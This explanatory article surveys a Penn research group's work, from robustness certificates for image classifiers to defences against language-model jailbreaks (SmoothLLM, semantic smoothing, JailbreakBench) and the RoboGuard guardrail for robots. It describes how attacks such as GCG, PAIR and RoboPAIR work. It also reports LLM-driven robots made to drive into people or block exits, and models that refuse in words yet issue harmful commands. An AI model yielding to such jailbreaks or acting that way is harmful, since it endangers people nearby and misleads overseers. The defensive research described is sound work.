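# The Hassani–Pappas collaboration at Penn, from robust learning to robot safety

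## The group and its early work on robust machine learning

Hamed Hassani and George J. Pappas are professors of electrical and systems engineering at the University of Pennsylvania. Since about 2019 they have worked together on building machine learning systems that keep behaving correctly when their inputs change, whether because of bad weather or because someone is trying to cause a mistake. Their first joint papers on this problem dealt with programs that classify images. In 2023 they turned to chatbots, and later to robots controlled by language models.

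Hassani works on learning theory and optimisation. Pappas works on control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, and on formal verification, which tries to prove that a system can never reach a bad state. Alexander Robey, whose doctorate they supervised jointly, worked on most of the papers. According to his curriculum vitae, he was at Penn from 2018 to 2024, then was a postdoctoral researcher under Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University until May 2026, while also consulting for the security company Gray Swan AI. Eric Wong, a computer scientist at Penn, had experience with provable defences, having devised with Kolter one of the training methods that the group tested in 2019. Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at Penn's Wharton School, contributed theory on what a model must give up to be robust. Zachary Ravichandran joined for the robotics work. Penn Engineering's *What it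 will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) lists him as a doctoral student in the university's GRASP robotics laboratory, Hassani as associate professor and Pappas as UPS Foundation Professor of Transportation.

### Adversarial examples, certificates and jailbreaks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to every result. An image classifier built this way outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score.

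Changing the pixels of a photograph very slightly, in a well-chosen way, can make such a classifier label a panda as something else, even though a person sees no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation, usually written $\delta$. Perturbations can also be random, and a network that classifies randomly perturbed images correctly may still fail on chosen perturbations.

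A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a system behaves correctly for every input, or for a stated share of inputs, under stated assumptions. It goes further than testing a network against known attacks, which shows only that those attacks fail.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a related problem. Developers use safety training to teach them to refuse harmful requests (Robey, 2025, *Jailbreaking AI-Controlled Robots*). A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse. Like an adversarial example, it is found by searching for an input on which the training fails. The early results did not carry over directly, partly because there is no natural measure of how much a sentence has changed, as there is for an image.

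### A bound from control theory

How far can a network's output move when its input moves a little? The Lipschitz constant answers this for the whole network at once. It is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2\le L\,\|x-y\|_2\quad\text{for all inputs }x,y.$$

An upper bound on $L$ gives a robustness certificate. Suppose the top class outscores the runner-up by a margin of 2. The shortest change to the score vector that closes this gap lowers one score and raises the other equally, a distance of $2/\sqrt2$. Because the output moves at most $L$ times as far as the input, no perturbation shorter than $\text{margin}/(\sqrt2\,L)$ can change the decision. The certified radius is 0.14 with $L=10$ and 0.35 with $L=4$. If 10 was a loose estimate for the same network, the tighter bound certifies a larger radius without any change to the network.

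The simple estimate multiplies together the largest stretch of each layer. This gives a safe upper bound, but it can be too high because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. In a toy network with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs, the first layer might multiply the inputs by 3 and 0.5, and the second might multiply the neurons' outputs by 0.5 and 3. Each layer's largest stretch is 3, so the product bound is 9. But each path through the network multiplies by at most 1.5, and the true constant is 1.5.

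Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, closed much of this gap with an old device of control engineering. The group of authors included Hassani, Pappas and the control theorist Manfred Morari. Control engineers have long replaced a troublesome nonlinear component by an inequality that its inputs and outputs must satisfy; *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) traces the practice back to work of the 1960s. Common activations suit this treatment well. The ReLU, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, never has a slope below 0 or above 1. If a neuron's input changes by $u$ and its output by $v$, then

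$$v\,(u-v)\ge 0.$$

That is a quadratic constraint, and there is one for each neuron. For a network with one hidden layer, first weights $W_0$ and second weights $W_1$, let $d$ be the change in the input and $v$ the vector of changes in the neurons' outputs. Give each neuron's constraint a non-negative weight and collect the weights in a diagonal matrix $T$. Then search for the smallest $L^2$ such that, for every possible $d$ and $v$,

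$$\|W_1v\|^2-L^2\|d\|^2+2\,v^\top T\,(W_0d-v)\le 0.$$

The last term on the left cannot be negative for a real ReLU network, so the inequality implies $\|W_1v\|\le L\|d\|$, which is the Lipschitz bound. Finding the best $L^2$ and $T$ is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that standard software solves to its global optimum. Fazlyab and colleagues called the method LipSDP. On the toy network it gives exactly 1.5, with neuron weights of 0.25 and 9.

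The version just described, LipSDP-Neuron, has one weight per neuron. LipSDP-Layer makes all neurons in a layer share a weight, which is faster but gives a looser bound, about 4.6 on the toy network. For a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 735 seconds with LipSDP-Neuron and 473 with LipSDP-Layer. They also handled 50,000 neurons in about 12 and 4 minutes respectively, but only by splitting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying the bounds of the pieces, which brings back some of the earlier looseness.

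A third version, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints between pairs of neurons, and the paper presented it as the most accurate. Those constraints do not hold in general. If one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1, its output rises by 1, and if another's input rises from −2 to 0, its output does not change. The difference between the output changes is 1 and the difference between the input changes is −1, so the ratio is −1, outside the permitted range of 0 to 1. A bound that relies on these constraints is therefore not guaranteed to be valid. The other two versions do not use them, and the authors compared these versions with two rival methods on five-hidden-layer networks for handwritten digits. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than either rival, and robustly trained networks had smaller Lipschitz constants than ordinary ones.

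Later work still draws on this approach. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, treat a network's layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system, which speeds up the computation and extends it to convolutional networks. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents LipSDP as one of the main estimation methods. However, the networks in these experiments are small, and a single constant for all inputs has to cover the region where the network is most sensitive, so it can overstate the sensitivity near a particular image.

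### Training against snow

A certificate describes a network that already exists. To get a robust one in the first place, the usual method is adversarial training: at each step, find the perturbation that hurts the network most and train on that. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

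The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change invisible. A snowstorm alters nearly every pixel of a photograph by a large amount without changing the meaning of a road sign, so the snowy photograph lies outside any small ball around the original.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, kept the structure of the problem and replaced the addition:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(G(x,\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

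Here $G$ is a model of natural variation. It takes a picture $x$ and a setting $\delta$ and returns the same scene with, for example, light or heavy snow. For rotation, $G$ follows from geometry. Nobody has a formula for weather, so the authors trained a generative network on unlabelled images to produce the change. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case $G(x,\delta)=x+\delta$.

The method improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over the baselines when classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were tested on versions with snow, frost, altered brightness or altered contrast. The gain varied by condition, and someone must know in advance which kind of change to expect. The authors also found that the results depend on the quality of $G$, with better models of variation giving more robust classifiers. They showed that a model learned on one dataset could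 help on another, which slightly reduces the need to know the change in advance.

### What robustness costs

Networks that resist perturbations chosen to fool them tend to do worse on unaltered images. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) showed that, in at least one setting, this tradeoff is not due to a defect in current training methods.

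They considered two classes whose members scatter in bell curves around two centres, $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the first class making up a share $\pi$ of the data. The adversary may move any point by a distance $\varepsilon$ smaller than $\|\mu\|$. They proved that the best possible robust classifier is

$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(x^\top\mu\,\big(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|\big)-q/2\Big),\qquad q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

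Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the best ordinary classifier. If the classes are equally common, $q$ is zero and the same boundary is best for both ordinary and robust classification. Otherwise, the robust boundary shifts towards the rarer class, and no classifier of any kind can be best at both, however much data is available.

The authors illustrate this with an example in which $\|\mu\|=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and the rare class makes up 20 per cent of the data. By their formulas, moving from the ordinary rule to the robust one raises the ordinary error from 11.2 to 13.7 per cent and lowers the error under attack from 20.8 to 18.6 per cent. The increase in ordinary error comes from the rare class. Without an attack, the ordinary rule misclassifies 38 per cent of that class and the robust rule 65 per cent.

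It is less clear how much this explains about real networks. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has ten classes of equal size, yet adversarial training still lowers accuracy on it by about ten points, so class imbalance cannot be the reason there. The paper's three-class case suggests another mechanism. When the middle class makes up 30 per cent of the data and the classes on either side make up 35 per cent each, a rule that never chooses the middle class can have a lower error under attack than the best ordinary rule.

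If some cost is unavoidable, a designer may at least want to fix it in advance. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the doctoral thesis, does so by turning training into a problem with constraints. Putting its steps together, the task is

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\ \mathbb E[t(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\le t(x,y)\ \text{ for all }x,y\text{ and }\delta\in\Delta,$$

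$$\text{and}\quad\mathbb E\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le c.$$

The first constraint applies at every allowed perturbation, so it is really infinitely many constraints, and $t$ ends up equal to the worst loss around each example. The second limits the average loss on clean data to $c$. Optimisation theory assigns each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. The multipliers on the perturbations form a probability distribution in which more harmful perturbations are more likely, so the algorithm, called DALE, samples from an approximation of that distribution by adding noise to its search. The multiplier on the clean loss rises while that loss exceeds $c$ and falls once it drops below $c$. Earlier methods fixed this weight by hand.

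On CIFAR-10, standard training reached 94.0 per cent accuracy on clean pictures and almost zero under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. DALE with a budget of 0.8 reached 85.0 per cent on clean pictures and 50.1 per cent under attack, compared with 80.7 and 49.6 for TRADES, a well-known competing method. Another table in the thesis gives 83.8 per cent clean accuracy for what appears to be the same DALE setting, but in that table a budget of 0.7 gives 85.3 and 50.3, so DALE still scores higher than TRADES on both measures. Its advantage is mostly in clean accuracy, and it still misclassifies about half the pictures under attack.

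Even that half may overstate the network's robustness. A later chapter, written with Fabian Latorre and Volkan Cevher, points out that attacks of this type try to maximise the loss, which does not always cause an error. Suppose there are ten classes. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.11 and no other class more than 0.10, the loss is high (about 2.2) but the answer is correct. If it gives the right class 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51, the loss is low (about 0.7) but the answer is wrong. An attacker who maximises the loss would choose the first case and miss the error in the second. The chapter proposes that the attacker should instead maximise the lead of a wrong class over the right one, while the defender still minimises the loss. In any case, accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack.

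### Exempting rare perturbations

The other way to lower the cost is to ask for less. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require a classifier to withstand most perturbations and let it fail on a small fraction $\rho$ of them. For a classifier $h$ the aim is

$$\min_h\ \Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta)\ne y\big]>\rho\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is now random, for instance uniform over the allowed set. An example counts as a failure only if more than a share $\rho$ of its perturbations cause an error. This is awkward to optimise directly. The training algorithm instead minimises the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations, a quantity that finance uses to measure the risk of a portfolio, and estimates it by drawing random samples.

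In the bell-curve setting, for any fixed $\rho$ above zero, the gap between the best probabilistically robust error and the best ordinary error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, so it almost disappears when $d$ is large. At $\rho=0$ it does not shrink. The gap shrinks for positive $\rho$ because only movement along the line between the two centres can change the decision, and in high dimensions a random step goes almost entirely in other directions. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so a random step typically moves about one fifty-fifth of its length along any particular line. Robey and colleagues also constructed problems in which full robustness requires more and more training data as $\rho$ approaches zero, while the probabilistic version needs no more than ordinary learning.

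The experiments in Robey's thesis show the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. The figures are percentages for CIFAR-10, from a separate set of training runs. The last column gives the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under at least 99 per cent of random perturbations.

| Training method | Clean pictures | Chosen perturbations | 99% of random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
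| Standard | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Adversarial training | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 50.02 | 82.90 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

Clean accuracy stays within a point of standard training, and the last column improves on the best competitor by 5.65 points, which the thesis rounds to six. The probabilistic network is as vulnerable as the standard one to an attacker who searches for harmful perturbations. Both results have the same geometric explanation, which is that the dangerous directions are too rare for random sampling to hit often, but an attacker can look for them. Whether 0.71 per cent matters depends on where the perturbations come from, since the last column is the relevant one for sensor noise but close to irrelevant for an adversary.

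The thesis shows how the group's subject changed. Its first part covers perturbations of images, its second covers natural shifts such as changes in weather and differences between hospitals' medical images, and its third covers jailbreaks of language models. The third part includes SmoothLLM, a defence that again uses random perturbations, this time on the characters of a prompt.

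## SmoothLLM and the move to language models

In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and two colleagues showed that a computer search could find strings of apparent nonsense that made chatbots answer harmful requests when added to them. The attack, known as GCG, resembled the adversarial examples that Hassani and Pappas's group had studied in images. It mattered to far more people, because chatbots had come into wide use within a year. That December, Robey told Penn Engineering that no defence except the group's new one had yet been shown to stop the attack.

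Adversarial training, the usual remedy for images, requires retraining the network. This is too expensive for a large language model, and outsiders cannot retrain a model that its owner offers only through a paid interface. Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas (2023) therefore designed *SmoothLLM* as a defence that wraps around any model and changes only its inputs and outputs. In the same month, the four published PAIR, an automated test, with Dobriban and the Penn student Patrick Chao. Its results showed that prompts in ordinary language could get past the refusals of 2023's chatbots.

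### From noisy images to noisy prompts

SmoothLLM borrows from randomized smoothing, which Kolter and two other colleagues developed for image classifiers in 2019. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the leading class gets a share $p$ of the votes, no perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, this bound, called the certified radius, is 0.64. The guarantee holds because noisy copies of two nearby pictures look much alike, so the votes on them cannot differ much.

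The same argument does not work for text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for language models, which read items from a fixed vocabulary. An attack string of a hundred characters is also a large change to a short request, so noisy copies of the request with and without it hardly overlap. Robey and colleagues kept the vote but relied instead on the fact that GCG's strings are brittle. When they changed 10 per cent of the characters in each string, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) could fall below 1 per cent.

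The algorithm has four steps.

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, change a share $q$ of the characters at random. The "swap" version replaces scattered characters, "patch" replaces a consecutive run, and "insert" adds new ones.
3. Give each copy to the model. A judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases or a second model, decides whether each response is a jailbreak.
4. If more than half of the responses are jailbreaks, return one of those at random. Otherwise return one of the others.

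Step 4 looks odd because the program may return an answer it has just labelled a jailbreak. It works this way because the keyword judge that the authors used against GCG only detects refusals. The judge also labels harmless answers to ordinary questions as jailbreaks, and the program must still be able to return those. With a judge that recognises harm, the rule is harder to defend, because the program could block what the judge flags.

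Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to Vicuna, an open chatbot, and on 51 per cent of requests to Meta's Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, both figures fell below 1 per cent. Even two copies, at $q=10$ per cent, brought them down to about 14 and 3 per cent. The defence did less against PAIR. With ten copies and $q=5$ per cent, PAIR's success rate fell from 82 to 47 per cent on Vicuna, from 50 to 25 on GPT-4 and from 76 to 12 on GPT-3.5. The paper's headline chart shows a 29-fold reduction for GPT-3.5, but the authors tried many settings and charted the best result.

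They also tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. GCG relies on gradients, which SmoothLLM's random changes and vote do not provide. They therefore attacked a simplified stand-in and used the resulting attacks on SmoothLLM itself, where they did no better than ordinary GCG. Attacks that need no gradients, such as PAIR, do not face this obstacle.

SmoothLLM needs $N$ model calls for each question, far fewer than the roughly 256,000 that GCG uses for one string or the hundreds or thousands that smoothing needs for one image. The loss of ordinary performance is a more serious drawback, because the user receives an answer to a garbled question. With patches at $q=5$ per cent and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent. On OpenBookQA, a four-choice science test, it fell from 33.8 to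 25.6 per cent, about the same as guessing.

Robey and colleagues proposed a variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak, and reported that it followed instructions as well as the undefended model. As they describe it, however, the variant would also answer the original attack prompt whenever altering the copies had stopped the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the low attack success rates they report for it. In the journal version of *SmoothLLM* (2025), they claim "improved robustness", where the preprint had claimed the state of the art.

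### The guarantee

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack. The copies are independent, and the defence succeeds if the attack still works on no more than half of them. With $j$ for the number of copies on which it works,

$$\Pr[\text{success}]=\sum_{j=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}.$$

For $\alpha=0.7$, the defence succeeds with probability about 0.84 with 5 copies and 0.92 with 11. For $\alpha=0.4$, the probability falls from about 0.32 to 0.25, because a larger vote is more likely to match the more probable outcome for a single copy, which here is a successful attack. Even numbers of copies slightly favour the defender, since a tie counts as a successful defence. With two copies and $\alpha=0.4$, the attack has to work on both, so the defence succeeds with probability 0.64.

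Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a simpler rule. To keep the chance of failure below $\eta$, it is enough that

$$\alpha\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2N}}.$$

They present this as a requirement, but it is stricter than necessary. For a 95 per cent success rate with ten copies, it requires $\alpha\ge0.89$, while the binomial sum reaches 0.95 at $\alpha=0.7$.

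To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is "$k$-unstable": the jailbreak fails if at least $k$ characters of the string differ from the original, and works otherwise. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, of which $s$ belong to the attack string. The swap version picks $M=\lfloor qm\rfloor$ positions, and $i$ of them happen to fall within the string. At each position it draws a new character from an alphabet of $v$, which leaves the old character in place with probability $1/v$. Then

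$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,s)}h_i\,c_i,\qquad h_i=\binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M},\qquad c_i=\frac{1}{v^{i}}\sum_{\ell=k}^{i}\binom{i}{\ell}(v-1)^{\ell}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the probability that exactly $i$ positions fall within the string, and $c_i$ is the probability that at least $k$ of those characters really change. (The paper prints $\binom{M}{i}$ for the first binomial in $h_i$, which is a slip in the counting.)

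A typical Llama 2 prompt in the SmoothLLM paper had 168 characters, 96 of them in the attack string, drawn from an alphabet of 100. If $k=8$, changing 5 per cent of the prompt means changing 8 characters, all of which would have to be in the attack string. That gives $\alpha\approx0.01$ and practically no protection. Changing 10 per cent gives $\alpha\approx0.79$, and ten copies then succeed with probability 0.99. For a more fragile string with $k=5$, the same two settings give $\alpha$ values of 0.51 and 0.99. The choice of $q$ therefore matters more than the number of copies, and the right choice depends on $k$, which the defender does not know.

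### How brittle the attacks are

Unlike an image certificate, which covers every small perturbation, SmoothLLM's certificate covers only attacks that break in the assumed way. For other attacks, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such defences, concludes that the certificate gives no guarantee and the user is left with whatever the bare model does. The audit also shows that a defender needs at least six copies and near-unanimous agreement to conclude from the votes alone, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that most altered copies would defeat an attack. The two-copy version therefore cannot certify anything in this way, though it may work well in tests.

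Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption itself. They took 500 harmful requests, generated attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured success as they changed more and more characters. If the strings were $k$-unstable, success would drop to zero at some point. It declined gradually instead and then levelled off. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the attack success rate after $k$ changes was close to

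$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013,$$

so about 1.3 per cent of attempts survived however many characters changed. With patches the floor was about 4.3 per cent. PAIR declined more slowly and had a higher floor, since its prompts work through their meaning, and a reader can usually still understand a sentence with a few wrong letters.

They replaced the all-or-nothing assumption with a probabilistic one, much as the group had relaxed robustness for image classifiers. A string is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if, once at least $k$ of its characters have changed, the attack works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The bound becomes

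$$\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)\Pr[\text{at least }k\text{ changes fall within the string}].$$

In their example, a 240-character prompt contains a 100-character attack string. Setting $q=10\%$, $k=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ gives $\alpha\ge0.93$. They recommend ten copies for a 95 per cent guarantee, although two are enough by their formula.

The formula applies to one attack string facing fresh random changes, but the fitted curve averages over many strings, and more copies cannot fix this mismatch. Suppose 95 per cent of strings always fail after six changes and 5 per cent always work. The average success rate is then 5 per cent, whether the defender uses one copy or a hundred. To use the certificate safely, a defender would need a value of $\varepsilon$ that holds for each string. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also leave out attackers who adapt to the defence.

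### Rewriting instead of garbling

The group responded to attacks that work through meaning with a defence that changes a prompt's wording but keeps its sense. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, including Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite each copy in one of seven ways, such as correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, translating or summarising. The vote is the same as before, but rewriting each copy requires an extra model call.

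A small network learns which rewriting to choose for each prompt, with rewards for refusing attacks and for answering ordinary questions correctly. It came to favour summaries for attacks and lighter edits for everything else. Summarising an attack tends to remove the wording that disguises the harmful request.

PAIR prompts for 50 harmful behaviours, which had always worked on undefended Vicuna, worked 20 per cent of the time against semantic smoothing and 46 to 56 per cent of the time against the three versions of SmoothLLM. With semantic smoothing, Vicuna followed 44.2 per cent of instructions correctly, compared with 46.8 per cent undefended and 19 to 29 per cent under SmoothLLM. Llama 2's score fell further, from 44.7 to 31.1 per cent. When PAIR attacked the defended model directly, it succeeded 34 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 20 per cent on GPT-3.5. Semantic smoothing's network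 had trained on other examples of GCG, PAIR and the same instruction test, which probably helped. AutoDAN, which was not in that training, succeeded 42 per cent of the time when it attacked defended Vicuna directly.

Lin and colleagues retested both defences in 2026, along with Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains, and their own DR-Smoothing, which garbles each copy of the prompt and then rewrites it. The table gives their results for Vicuna as percentages, with attack success rates in the first three columns. Semantic smoothing and DR-Smoothing use a learned choice of rewriting.

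| Defence | GCG | PAIR, transferred | PAIR, adaptive | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 98 | – | 38.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 52 | 60 | 19.8 |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2 | 22 | 28 | 35.4 |
| DR-Smoothing | 0 | 20 | 22 | 36.7 |
| Erase-and-Check | 0 | 6 | 12 | 19.3 |

An independent team confirmed that rewriting prompts stops more attacks than garbling them and preserves more of the model's usefulness. Erase-and-Check stops still more of the PAIR attacks, but it halves the model's usefulness, as SmoothLLM does. All four models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how these defences would perform on current ones.

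### JailbreakBench

In 2023, nearly every paper used different criteria for which responses counted as successful attacks. Many of the early figures also came from AdvBench, a collection of 520 test requests, 24 of which were for almost the same thing.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) aims to make jailbreaking results comparable. Robey, Dobriban, Wong, Hassani and Pappas wrote the paper with researchers from ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI. The benchmark has 100 harmful behaviours, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, and 55 of them are new. Each is paired with a benign behaviour on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that misused charitable donations. A defence that only reacts to alarming words will refuse both.

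To choose a judge, the authors had three experts label 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, and added 100 harmless examples. The experts agreed with one another about 95 per cent of the time. Keyword matching gave the same label as the expert majority in only 56 per cent of cases, and it wrongly flagged 64 per cent of the responses that were not jailbreaks. That error inflates attack success, so it does not make SmoothLLM's early results against GCG look better. GPT-4 agreed with the expert majority in 90.3 per cent of cases and Meta's Llama 3 70B in 90.7 per cent. The authors chose Llama 3 because anyone can download it and its owner cannot change it without notice. They do not let entrants use it in their attacks or defences.

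The benchmark also keeps shared records of each test's prompts, responses, judge verdicts, settings and number of queries. Many researchers had withheld their prompts for fear of misuse. Chao and colleagues argued that the code for most attacks was already public and that defenders could train on the records. They showed their results to leading AI companies before publishing.

Their retest of SmoothLLM, with ten copies and swaps at $q=10$ per cent, gave less favourable results than the original paper. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 80 to 4 per cent, but PAIR's fell only from 69 to 55. A random-search attack, whose success rate SmoothLLM had earlier reduced to near zero, still succeeded in 68 per cent of cases on Vicuna and 56 per cent on GPT-4.

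The judge inside the defence may partly explain this result. For this test SmoothLLM used Llama Guard, a smaller safety model that had missed 61 per cent of jailbreaks in the comparison of judges, and the program can return a missed jailbreak as a safe answer. Even so, *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) found that SmoothLLM works better with Llama Guard than with keyword matching, though it needs much more computation.

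The retest reused attacks found on undefended models, so its figures are a lower bound on how often an attacker who adapts to the defence could succeed. PAIR never succeeded on Llama 2 in this benchmark, but even without a defence Llama 2 also refused more than 60 per cent of the harmless counterparts to the harmful requests, compared with 9 per cent for Vicuna.

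## RoboGuard, a check on robot plans made by language models

A language model that can be jailbroken to produce harmful text may also control a machine. An LLM planner is a large language model that turns a spoken or written request into a sequence of robot actions, such as driving to a room and inspecting an object there. In October 2024, Robey, Ravichandran, Hassani, Pappas and Vijay Kumar, the dean of Penn Engineering, reported getting three such systems to act harmfully.

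*Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots* (Wojcik, 2024), the university's account, reports that the researchers' automated test, RoboPAIR, needed only days to reach a 100 per cent success rate at jailbreaking three systems: the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot; the Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled research vehicle; and Dolphins, a self-driving simulator from NVIDIA. Penn told the companies before it published the study. Pappas said that language models were "just not safe enough when integrated with the physical world". Hassani told *IEEE Spectrum* that jailbreaking a robot could prove "far more alarming" than jailbreaking a chatbot (Choi, *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*). The researchers had also shared their findings with leading AI companies, and they did not ask roboticists to stop using language models.

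The university overstated the novelty of the weaknesses when it called them "previously unidentified and unknown", because another group had published a study called BadRobot that July. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) counts BadRobot "among the first" systematic investigations of the risk, and *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) notes that it demonstrated attacks on real robots. BadRobot also found that a model can refuse a request in words and still issue the commands to carry it out. A defence that looks for refusals in the text, as SmoothLLM's keyword judge does, would count that response as safe.

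Whether a command is harmful also depends on the surroundings. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is safe in an open space but catastrophic near a cliff. A list of forbidden words or commands cannot capture that difference.

### From English rules to a plan checker

The group responded with RoboGuard, a guardrail. A guardrail is a component outside the main model that checks or changes what the system does. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues described RoboGuard in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), first as a preprint and then in a journal version accepted in February 2026. They wanted a check that took account of the robot's surroundings, worked with any LLM planner, did not interfere with ordinary tasks and ran fast enough to use during a mission.

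Before the robot starts work, a designer gives RoboGuard a list of the robot's commands and some rules in plain English. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. During the mission, the robot uses its sensors to build a world model, a current record of the places, objects and people around it. RoboGuard's world model is a graph of the regions where the robot can drive, the connections between them, and the region from which it can reach each object or person.

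A second language model, which the designers call the "root of trust", reads the rules, the commands and the graph. It is not given the user's request, so a jailbreak addressed to the planner does not reach it. It reasons step by step about what each rule means in this particular place, then writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. The basic statements are commands applied to places, such as goto(office). The operator $G$ means "always" and $F$ means "at some point from now on". Other operators express "next" and "until", and the symbols $\neg$, $\wedge$ and $\rightarrow$ mean "not", "and" and "implies".

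Take a building with a hall, an exit doorway, an office where a person is sitting, and a store room behind the office. The trusted model might write

$$\varphi_{\text{safe}}=G\,\neg\text{goto(office)}\ \wedge\ G\big(\text{goto(doorway)}\rightarrow F\,\neg\text{goto(doorway)}\big).$$

The first part keeps the robot away from the person. The second part lets it drive to the doorway only if it does something else afterwards, so that it does not block the exit.

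No language model takes part in the rest of the process. Software converts the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the plan one step at a time. For this formula, three states are enough:

| Current state | Next step: hall | Next step: doorway | Next step: office | May the plan end here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (start) | Clear | At doorway | Violated | Yes |
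| At doorway | Clear | At doorway | Violated | No |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | No |

The plan "hall, doorway, hall" ends in the clear state and passes. The plan "hall, doorway" ends at the doorway and fails. Any plan that includes the office fails, wherever it ends.

RoboGuard repeats the process as the map changes. In one demonstration, the researchers ordered a robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard generated no rules and let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, it generated a rule that stopped the robot from approaching them.

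### Tests in simulation

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a planner based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and also used GPT-4o as the trusted model. They chose seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and driving into a person. They worded each behaviour in ten ways and tried every wording in small indoor, large indoor and outdoor settings, with objects and regions added or removed at random. This gave 210 trials for each kind of attack. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

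| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Fixed template | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded planner | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| RoboPAIR, shown RoboGuard's verdicts | – | 2.5 |
| RoboPAIR, also shown the world model | – | 2.9 |
| RoboPAIR, also shown the inferred rules | – | 3.8 |
| RoboPAIR, shown all of these | – | 5.2 |

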